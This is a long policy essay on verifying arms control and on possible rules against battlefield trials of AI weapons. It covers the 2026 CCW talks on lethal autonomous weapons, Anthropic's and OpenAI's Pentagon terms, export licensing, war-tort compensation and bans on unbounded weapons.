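States often refuse to let inspectors in even when they have nothing to hide, so the condition that compliance can be checked is harder to meet than it looks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they refuse.

Suppose that a state would gain 10 by cheating on a treaty and getting away with it, and would lose 30 if caught. Once inspectors have more than a 25 per cent chance of catching it, cheating no longer pays, because 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. So inspectors don't have to see everything. But they also learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as where the air defences are. Suppose they must visit 40 sites to have that 25 per cent chance, and that after 30 sites the other side would know enough to be tempted to attack. No number of visits then works. In general, if t is how much the inspectors see, a deal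 needs

minimum t that deters cheating ≤ t ≤ maximum t that is safe to show

and if the minimum is above the maximum, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

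Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Checking limits on those forces would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how small its stocks of war material were.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can sometimes widen the gap between the two limits. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one production site in each country. At the Soviet site, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Luck may also have played a part. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval in a rival state can open the way to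 agreements, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the year the successful round of talks began.

These inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and according to the United States, Russia began testing the 9M729 missile in 2008. That sequence fits the finding in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, while earlier, weaker ones had some.

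Coe and Vaynman's theory is about limits on what states build. It explains less about bans on use, because an army attacked with gas knows it at once and needs no inspector. This may be why the Geneva Protocol could work without inspectors.

AI weapons lack that advantage. Scharre and Lamberth note that a bomb with clever software can look exactly like one without it, and the victims of a strike can't tell whether a person or a program chose them. An inspector would have to see the software, and the owner could change it as soon as the inspector left. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) considers how civilian uses complicate such agreements. AI raises this problem too, because armies and companies often use the same models.

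The trade-off is especially bad for battlefield trials. To show that it had tested a drone properly before using it, a state would have to reveal the results. Thorough results would include the conditions in which the drone fails, which an enemy could exploit.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest setting limits on things outsiders can observe. States worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, just as the INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones because they look alike. Such a ban would be far easier to check, but Ukraine, which depends on these drones to survive, would never accept it. States could also agree on how armed robot ships must behave near one another, or track the chips used to train AI. The 2023 study of nuclear inspections, which its author did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, offers cautious grounds for hope about checking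 AI development that needs a great deal of computing power, but the software that lets a drone recognise tanks needs much less.

### Has any treaty forbidden a combat trial?

No treaty appears to have banned combat trials themselves. The closest is the 1899 Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)*, which banned parties at war with each other from dropping explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature".

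The ban on bombing from balloons was in effect a ban on using a weapon before it was ready, because nobody could aim from a balloon. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), an American delegate, Captain Crozier, warned that the bombs might fall on people with no part in the fighting. He proposed that the ban last five years because he expected the technology to improve.

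The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from balloons had two weaknesses that any similar rule for AI would need to avoid. It expired on a fixed date, whether or not balloons had reached some standard of accuracy. And the countries that led in the technology had no reason to renew it. In 1907 France, the strongest air power, opposed an extension, and Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan also stayed out, while Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, signed. Four years later an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on Turkish and Arab forces in Libya. *Use of balloons in the war between Italy and Turkey*, a legal note from the time, discussed whether the declaration applied, but Italy had not signed the version then in force.

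Other treaties ban some combat trials incidentally, because they ban every use of the weapon.

| Agreement | Test on a range | First use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration, 1899 | Allowed | Banned between members, for gas-only projectiles |
| Balloon declarations, 1899 and 1907 | Allowed | Banned between members, for a limited time |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Allowed | Banned |
| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Banned, apart from work on protection | Banned |
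| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | Allowed | Banned |
| Nuclear test treaties, 1963 and 1996 | Partly banned in 1963, fully in 1996 | Not covered |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned | No rule on use, but neither side could own the missiles |

The nuclear test treaties are unusual because they restrict tests rather than use in war. President Kennedy assured senators in 1963 that that year's test ban treaty did not limit his power to use nuclear weapons in war. On that reading, a government would break the treaty by exploding a new bomb over its own desert, but not by first exploding it over an enemy. This gap has done no harm, because other things have kept governments from using nuclear weapons in war since then. But armies already use AI weapons every day, so a treaty that banned testing them at home but not using them in war would encourage the wartime trials it was supposed to prevent.

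## What limits on military AI are states and companies now setting?

To stop wartime trials, a rule would have to govern a weapon's first use in war. The closest governments have come to such a rule is a set of clauses on lethal autonomous weapons, which experts drafted between 2024 and 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The clauses don't bind anyone yet, and they don't cover Lavender, Maven and other programs that propose targets to people. In November 2026, the CCW's 128 member states extended work on the clauses by two years without deciding whether they would become a treaty. Meanwhile, an American AI company tried to set its own limit, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk.

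### A drone nobody has tested

The experts' draft of December 2025 would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be both anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Suppose a commander sends an untested tank-hunting drone with one small warhead into an area two kilometres across for twenty minutes. Its effects are limited, because it can destroy at most one thing in that area. But nobody can anticipate whether that will be a tank or a tractor, so the draft would forbid the attack if farmers were at work there. Without the word "anticipated", the commander could argue that the boundary and the small warhead were enough, though the ordinary rules on distinction and proportionality would still apply.

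Israel wanted to remove the reference to anticipating a weapon's effects. Its delegate argued on 2 September 2026 that the law requires only reasonable efforts to assess the expected civilian harm from the information available before an attack, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. The delegate added that nobody could meet a duty to anticipate a weapon's effects because unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States was willing to work with the idea of anticipating effects but opposed turning it into a new prohibition.

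"Anticipated" doesn't have to mean "known for certain", and Israel's objection is sound only if it does. Gunners anticipate that some shells will land beyond the target, and they can plan for it because they know roughly how many will. Israel's own standard, a reasonable effort to assess expected harm, also requires some knowledge of how the weapon behaves. Pakistan's delegate made a similar point in the same debate.

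The ban was still in the text a few hours before the experts adopted their final report. In a session on 4 September, Türkiye's delegate listed the ban's paragraph among those containing the word "must". The United Nations transcript of that session doesn't show whether the ban still included the word "anticipated".

### What happened to the testing clause?

The December draft only recommended tests and realistic simulations. The July 2026 draft strengthened that clause, and the ICRC welcomed its call for tests in "realistic and variable" environments in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft also asked states to ensure that a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, and that people can trace and explain what it did.

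According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted GGE on LAWS report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft didn't mention them either, but the chair put them back in the first half of 2026, and several delegations thanked him for it in September. On this point, the final report is much weaker than the July draft, though no weaker than the December one.

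The testing clause very probably stayed in the adopted report. In the debate of 2 September, delegates disagreed about how to describe simulations but did not dispute that states should test. The United States wanted to rewrite the whole paragraph, but kept testing in its own version. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the cuts. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair summarised the adopted report. He said its risk-reduction measures were based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", which is almost the same wording that had opened the paragraph on testing.

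That opening was weaker than in earlier drafts, which asked states to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. The new version asked only that people be able to understand them. The chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript. A thorough test report that no commander had read would satisfy the new version but not the earlier ones.

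| December 2025 draft | By the end of the September 2026 session | What this means for an untested weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Still there, though perhaps without "anticipated" | Probably the biggest obstacle to using it near civilians |
| Use only against military objects | Missing since July | It could attack targets that are harder to recognise |
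| No making or transferring weapons that could never be lawful | The chair deleted it on 3 September | Little, unless the design could never be lawful |
| Legal reviews, as a recommendation | Now a "must", within each state's existing obligations | Little change |
| Testing and realistic simulation, as a recommendation | Very probably still there, in different words | States should test it but don't have to |
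| Nothing on predictability or reliability | In the July draft, but not in the final report | No standard that test results have to meet |
| States must consider the rules during design and development | Missing | Less pressure to find faults early |

The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, which would have made testing easier. Its example of a target this would exclude was a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. Testers can measure how reliably a drone recognises a tank, but testing its cameras won't show whether it can tell what a bus is being used for that day.

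Another clause in the December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, a weapon that learns could try out new behaviour in combat without its commander having decided on a trial. This clause also seems to have survived, since Türkiye's delegate said on the last day that his government understood it to mean that a weapon may still act by itself within limits that a person has authorised.

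### "A testing ground"

The diplomats discussed battlefield trials only briefly. On 2 September the chair said his team had adjusted the wording over time to limit testing to simulations, so that no "battleground will become a testing ground". Brazil's delegate warned against any change that might suggest states could test autonomous weapons in real operations.

The wording wouldn't achieve this. It recommends simulations but doesn't address what an army may learn from its first attacks. A state could run a few simulations, send the weapon to the front with engineers to record the results, and claim to have followed the recommendation.

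If states took the chair's explanation literally, they would also lose some of their best evidence, which comes from firing ranges and exercises that are neither battlegrounds nor simply simulations. Ireland's delegate objected that purely virtual tests would not be enough. Mexico's delegate wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. Britain's delegate thought simulations might not always be necessary, because other methods could sometimes show how a weapon would perform.

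Russia proposed the phrase "simulations in the operational environment". This could mean a computer model of a war zone or a rehearsal inside a real one, and such a rehearsal would come close to what Brazil wanted to prevent. The ICRC proposed clearer wording, under which simulations would represent, as closely as feasible, the environment where the army expects to use the weapon.

Ukraine supported simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Its delegate said that any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable weapon, and called the clause on this "ordinary common sense". Ukraine's own rules for foreign products are less strict, and set no minimum for testing before a unit takes a product to the front.

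### Why did "predictable and reliable" disappear?

Governments resisted these words for several reasons. Russia's delegate said that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how armies would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. China wanted to delete three of the four terms, arguing that international rules should leave room for countries' different military circumstances. The United States objected that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and argued that the text should therefore tie testing to existing rules on attacks.

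Türkiye's delegate made a more technical objection, that no learning system is perfectly predictable and a strict reading would demand a guarantee nobody can give. France also thought complete explainability might be impossible or unnecessary. Both asked for the word "adequately", which would have dealt with this objection quite well. A drone could count as adequately predictable if its owners knew how often it mistook tractors for tanks and in what conditions.

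On 2 September, India was willing to accept the words "predictable" and "reliable" with some changes, and Israel suggested that autonomous weapons should operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner". Even these two words were gone when the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support.

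Scholars from Utrecht University and a partner institute had argued during the session that much of the substance would survive without an explicit standard, because a law that requires people to anticipate a weapon's effects already requires some predictability. They also proposed that states keep operational logs so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon had done. The argument about predictability is good as long as "anticipated" stays in the text, but an explicit standard would have made it easier to challenge a state that tested its weapon and used it despite bad results.

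### The decision of 21 November

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended early on 21 November.

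The members agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish negotiating one by the end of 2026.

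At the previous review conference, in 2021, the members had already agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and set aside ten days for it, so the word "elaborate" alone does not show progress. This time they have agreed to elaborate an instrument and have a common text to start from. Support for new law has also grown, from 40 countries in 2021. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one government can still prevent an agreement.

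In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported that call. The Assembly can only recommend negotiations, however, and fewer states support more specific commitments. In September, only 76 were on record as ready to begin treaty negotiations.

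Some opponents of a treaty still accept limits. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, that people must control them, and that each state should choose how. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. They might do so if they aim better than frightened soldiers, but a government that makes this claim needs test results to support it, which is a reason for more testing.

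The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The first would come close to a ban on using untested weapons, because nobody can show that a weapon is predictable without testing it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing law continues to apply while the talks go on. If engineers update a drone's software every six weeks, as in Ukraine, it will go through about 17 versions before the experts' two years are over.

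### Promises outside the CCW

Governments have also made promises about AI that are not legally binding. None of the main ones sets a condition for a weapon's first use in war, though all mention testing.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. They agree that armed forces should test military AI rigorously, for well-defined uses and throughout its life. The declaration sets no minimum standard and doesn't require an army to finish any particular test before it uses a system. An army could describe its first attacks with a new system as part of this lifelong testing.

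International summits on responsible military AI have produced similar texts. The declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, again called for robust testing, along with risk assessments and human responsibility for weapons. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that the United States and China did not.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers AI in general. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help armies, since a fault in a commercial model may also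 affect military software built on it.

Britain plans to seek an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks might include testing, but the British government has not said that they would apply to weapons.

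### Anthropic's two conditions

Companies can also set limits, because armies depend on them for the most advanced AI models. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, to agree.

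Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the condition on weapons in a public statement shortly before the deadline. He wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

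Anthropic was thus trying to withhold Claude from a use for which it thought the model was not ready. The condition did not cover decision support, so it did not bar Claude from the Maven system, which reportedly used the model during the attacks on Iran. Amodei's statement also gave no error rate and named no test that Claude would have to pass before Anthropic changed its mind. That made it harder for the Pentagon, or anyone else, to judge whether the company was right.

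Pentagon officials replied that they had no wish to use Claude in either way, but objected to letting a supplier decide what the armed forces could do within the law. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government for how it fights a war but have no such power over Anthropic. A commander also needs to know that software will not stop working during an operation because its maker disapproves.

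Suppliers routinely tell their customers what a product cannot safely do. An engine maker can refuse to approve an engine for high altitudes without being accused of trying to make the air force's decisions. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of this kind. Its condition on surveillance instead concerned people's rights, and would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

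When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems. The Pentagon issued the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in the first case, finding that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported,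 but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

### What could another company do?

The California ruling supports a company's right to say publicly, without government punishment, that its model is not good enough for weapons. Neither ruling orders a company to sell a model to the Pentagon. During the dispute, however, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and neither ruling bars the government from using it against another company.

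Selling the model and limiting its use is much riskier. A written condition does little to restrict an army if the company can't find out how the army uses the model, and armies do much of this work on classified networks. The company could enforce its condition by training the model to refuse certain tasks or by withholding an update, but the appeals court accepted that kind of influence as a security risk. The Pentagon's case for excluding a company therefore gets stronger as the company becomes better able to keep its model out of a weapon.

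The Pentagon can also turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Under its published terms, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The terms also cite Directive 3000.09's requirement to test autonomous systems in realistic conditions before deployment. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, which makes it hard to use them in a drone that must work without a radio link.

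OpenAI's contract includes testing but doesn't give the company a veto over military policy, so the Pentagon found it easier to accept. The company says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when they signed it, even if officials later loosen the directive. That could matter because the White House has ordered an update. But the Pentagon still decides whether the test results are good enough. If OpenAI thought a model unready and the Pentagon's testers disagreed, the published terms would give the company little basis for stopping its use.

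## What rule could end battlefield trials, and would states keep it?

OpenAI's contract leaves the Pentagon to judge the test results, and the CCW's clauses are not yet binding. Only governments could make a rule strong enough to end battlefield trials, and they would be tempted to break it whenever a new weapon might give them an advantage. Whether they kept it would depend largely on how much early use harmed their own interests.

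### Two states and one new weapon

Suppose two rival states have each developed a similar AI weapon and must decide whether to finish testing it or field it early. If both finish testing, each gets a payoff of 3, because both have a reliable weapon and neither has a lead. If both field early, each gets 2, because neither has a lead and both suffer failures from incomplete testing. If only one fields early, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

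| | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A fields early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

A does better by fielding early whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B also fields early. The same is true for B, so both field early and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both waited. Promising each other to wait doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

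Fielding early is worth 1 more than waiting, whether or not the other state waits. If failures or penalties reduce its value by c, fielding early is worth 4 − c against a state that waits and 2 − c against one that doesn't, while waiting is still worth 3 and 1. When c is 1.5, for example, fielding early is worth only 2.5 and 0.5. Both states will wait whenever c is above 1.

The government that decides to field a weapon early must expect to bear the penalty itself. If early fielding has a one in five chance of being discovered, the penalty must be more than 5. Harm to foreign civilians, H in the earlier inequality, adds nothing to c unless someone penalizes the government for it. An army that treats its failures as useful data, as Hoijtink describes, will give little weight even to the harm it suffers itself.

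A rival can also punish a state for fielding a weapon early. Suppose the two states face this choice again with each new weapon, and each waits only as long as the other does. A state that breaks the arrangement gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because both then field early. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, its later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least one half. Two states that expect a long rivalry could therefore keep the arrangement without a court, provided each can tell when the other has broken it.

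### A trial or an ordinary attack?

Observers often could not tell a battlefield trial from an ordinary attack. If two identical drones took off from the same field and dived on the same kind of tank, one to destroy it and the other to find out whether the software works, the two flights would look the same to a satellite. Many real flights serve both purposes, like those of the Ukrainian drones that carry Occam's software.

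A rule against trials would thus require proof of motive, and a commander can nearly always name a military purpose. It would also give armies a reason to stop measuring how weapons perform, because a unit that sent no engineers and kept no recordings could say it had run no trial. Everyone would then learn less from the unit's mistakes.

A better rule would regulate the use of insufficiently tested weapons, whatever the commander hopes to learn. It would also cover a desperate unit that launches an untested drone and collects no data. Export law offers a partial model. In *Vom Freizeitobjekt zum Militärgut*, the law firm CMS explains that under German law, a drone's technical design determines whether it is a military good, regardless of who receives it or why. In practice, according to the firm, the licensing agency often looks at a product's first use to infer what it was designed for.

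Outsiders would then need to know whether the tests took place before the first attack. Inspectors under the INF Treaty told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by the neutrons its warheads emitted, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No instrument can do this for a drone's software. Fujimoto and Benz think methods for examining a model's inner workings are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

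Inspectors would have to rely on records instead. Before using a weapon, a state could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The state would have to show the file itself only if something went wrong. The fingerprint would prove that the file existed before the attack, though not that the tests were adequate, without revealing the weapon's weaknesses to an enemy.

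### Five possible rules

| Rule | Who would enforce it | What outsiders could check | Easiest way round it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence before first use | A national testing office | That a test file existed in time | Run easy tests, or call a new weapon an update | Approval of drugs and airliners |
| Staged release with approval that expires | The same office | Roughly where the army uses the weapon | Renew every approval automatically | Advance approval of changes to medical devices |
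| Licences for makers' trials in foreign wars | The exporting government | Shipments and company records | Develop the product in the country at war | Arms export controls |
| Compulsory reports and compensation | A tribunal, claims commission or national court | Wreckage, craters and deaths | Deny the strike | Air accident reporting, and payments to victims' families |
| Ban on weapons whose effects nobody can bound | Other members of a treaty | Numbers, warheads and range | Link many small weapons after the inspection | Bans on gas and germ weapons |

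### Evidence before first use

Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that a drug works, not just that it is safe, before selling it. A similar rule for weapons could demand more evidence as the possible damage grows. Suppose it allowed at most 0.1 expected bystander deaths per use, calculated from the highest failure rate that the tests had not ruled out. For a drone that could kill two bystanders, the tests would have to rule out failure rates above 5 per cent, which by the statistical rule of three takes 60 trials without a failure. A weapon that could kill 200 would need 6,000 such trials, and a swarm that could kill 100,000 would need three million.

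No army could run three million trials, so this rule would effectively ban the swarm until somebody finds another kind of proof. It would delay the small drone by only a few days or weeks. Governments could argue about the figure of 0.1, but they would not have to agree on which weapons count as AI.

The main weakness is that each state would certify its own weapons. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Other countries could at least bar the aircraft, and China grounded it before the United States did. A country under missile attack has no similar way to keep an unsafe weapon out of use. A national testing office that answers to the legislature is the best available enforcer, but a government can cut its staff, as the Pentagon did with DOT&E.

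### Approval that runs out

A minimum standard alone would not deal with weapons that change after approval. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, where a change in how a system behaves can reopen its approval. They also suggest borrowing from the FDA, the American drug regulator, which lets medical device makers get a limited range of changes approved in advance. For example, a Ukrainian drone maker could have advance permission to switch radio frequencies as often as it liked, but would have to repeat the tests after retraining the software that recognises targets. That would let most six-weekly updates through without delay.

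The software could enforce the expiry date. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Military Goods)* (2025), which covers equipment that companies take abroad to show to buyers, gives exporters the option of programming software to stop working within 12 months. The licence calls this "time bombing". Soldiers would have good reason to dislike a weapon that might shut down during an attack. An expired drone would be safer if it went back to attacking only targets that a pilot had picked.

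Staged release would still not end battlefield trials, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which stage an army had reached. But they might notice if a drone approved only for unpopulated areas flew over a town.

### A licence to test in someone else's war

A rule on companies' trials in foreign wars would require the least new law, because companies already need permission to take weapons abroad. Under the British licence for demonstrations, the exporter must normally keep control of the goods, bring them home within a year and keep records for at least four years. Demonstration "shall not include evaluation", and the licence doesn't cover Ukraine or equipment specially designed for unmanned aircraft. A British company that wants to test a drone at the Ukrainian front therefore needs a different licence, and officials can attach conditions to it.

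They could require the results of earlier tests, a request from the Ukrainian forces for that kind of product, and a full report afterwards, including any wrong targets. Ukraine's rules let a unit leave the results out of a combat report, but the company's government could insist on getting them. It also has legal power over the company. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*, British officials inspect exporters' records on site, and breaking export controls can bring up to ten years in prison. None of the other rules would start with such enforcement.

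Germany has been making exports easier. In March 2026 it issued a temporary general licence for air and sea defence equipment going to Ukraine and six Gulf states. *Zur rechtlichen Einordnung der AGG Nr. 48* (2026), a legal analysis by the Bundestag's research staff, explains that the licence automatically approved any export that met its terms, though items on Germany's list of weapons of war still needed a separate permit. According to Interfax-Ukraine, companies could register up to 30 days after their first delivery and then had to report monthly. The government might therefore have learned of a shipment only after it had arrived. Such late notice is reasonable for a proven radar that a city under attack needs quickly, but much less so for software that nobody has used before.

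A company could avoid the rule by developing its product in Ukraine. British export law covers software, but a model that a Ukrainian subsidiary trains on Ukrainian servers may never cross the British border. The rule would also not cover armies that test their own weapons, so it would not have affected Lavender or the Precision Strike Missile.

### Making states pay

A rule that made states pay for the harm their weapons do would also cover those armies. The law professor Rebecca Crootof calls such harm a "war tort". In ordinary law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages, even if no one committed a crime.

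A war crime generally requires someone to have acted on purpose or recklessly, so if an autonomous weapon attacks civilians and nobody intended or recklessly risked it, no one has committed a war crime. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this doesn't apply to a machine, which can't commit a crime. The state is still responsible for violations of the law, and *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposed that it should have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was careless, a rule lawyers call strict liability. A second article with the same title (Crootof, 2022) extended the proposal to other weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians, for which states currently owe nothing.

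Strict liability has two advantages over a rule that punishes carelessness. Victims don't have to find out which programmer, tester or officer made the mistake, which they could rarely do. It also gives states a reason to consider how often they use a weapon. A state that is liable only for carelessness pays nothing if it takes reasonable care each time, even if it had no good reason to use the weapon at all. In the earlier inequality, strict liability moves part of H into C.

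Iran Air Flight 655 shows why the question of fault matters. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the new Aegis combat system, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crootof writes that Aegis had mislabelled it as a fighter. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked and that the crew had misread its data. Under strict liability, the families would not have needed to resolve that dispute. The United States offered compensation early on but contested Iran's lawsuit for years. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million without admitting fault.

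That is about $213,000 for each person on board. At the same rate, compensation for the 21 confirmed deaths in Lamerd would total about $4.5 million, or perhaps twice that after inflation. The contract to quadruple production of the missile is worth more than $4 billion. Compensation on this scale would mean a great deal to the families but would hardly deter the Pentagon, though the published record that came with each payment might deter it more.

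Crootof acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if the states involved accept its authority, and in 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted it in general. The United States, Russia, China and France did not. States might be more willing to accept a special tribunal with a narrow task that let independent representatives sue on behalf of victims. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) also covers claims commissions, victims' funds and national courts.

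A single country could start on its own. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations. They base the proposal on an American scheme from the Second World War era that covers private contractors injured or killed by war hazards. Congress has kept that scheme going for eighty years, so it can't easily argue that such claims are impossible to administer.

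Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that making states pay for lawful harm, under something close to strict liability, would probably disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests in the law of war. An army could increase the compensation its enemy owed by hiding its guns among houses. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues, against the wider case for immunity, that neither legal theory nor doctrine requires it and that the policy reasons for it are inadequate. Crootof's proposal for autonomous weapons allows a state to argue that victims knowingly took an unreasonable risk, but that defence would not help if an army had hidden its guns among other people's homes.

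Liability might also encourage governments to deny their strikes, as the United States did over Lamerd. A shared fund could pay victims without proof of who had fired, but the state responsible would then bear little of the cost. Aviation handles a similar conflict by keeping safety reports separate from punishment. In the United States, pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the regulator sees the reports. Armies could treat reports of targeting errors that harmed nobody the same way, and leave deaths to the claims process.

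A trial of a foreign product also raises the question of who pays for civilian harm. Zigane (2026) asks which state is accountable, and to whom, when an AI application selects a target and civilians die. Crootof would hold the state that fielded the weapon accountable. Under that rule, if a Ukrainian unit flew a British company's drone, Ukraine would owe the compensation even though the company would keep the data. An export licence could correct this by requiring the company to pay into a compensation fund before the trial.

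### A ban on weapons without a known limit

No compensation fund could cover a failure that killed 100,000 people, so an outright ban makes more sense for weapons that could fail on that scale. The ban would apply to any weapon for which engineers could not show that the damage would stay within a tolerable limit, such as a cyber agent that chooses its own route from one network to the next.

A ban on all use would apply whether or not an attack was a trial, but other states would still have to find out that the weapon existed, preferably before its first use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of another member they suspect of cheating, but no such inspection has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories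 highly feasible within two to four years, but expects secrecy and a lack of political will to hinder them. It adds that inspectors may not know what to look for if the weapon is of a new kind.

Inspectors could count drones and weigh their warheads, but they would have much more trouble preventing an army from linking a thousand permitted drones under one program once the inspection was over. The best argument for the ban is that most states would give up little, since few of them need such a weapon today. But it would not have prevented any of the deaths in Gaza, Lamerd or Minab.

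### What could raise the cost above 1?

Failures that hurt the army's own side can be costly enough, but often only after the decision, as with the jammed rifles in Vietnam.

Legislatures have more power over their own armed forces than any foreign court. Congress already makes full production depend on operational testing. It could also withhold money for using an AI weapon in combat until the testing office had reported on it, which would immediately affect the programme manager. Such a condition would work only in countries where the legislature controls the money and is willing to oppose the armed forces, so it would not restrain Russia.

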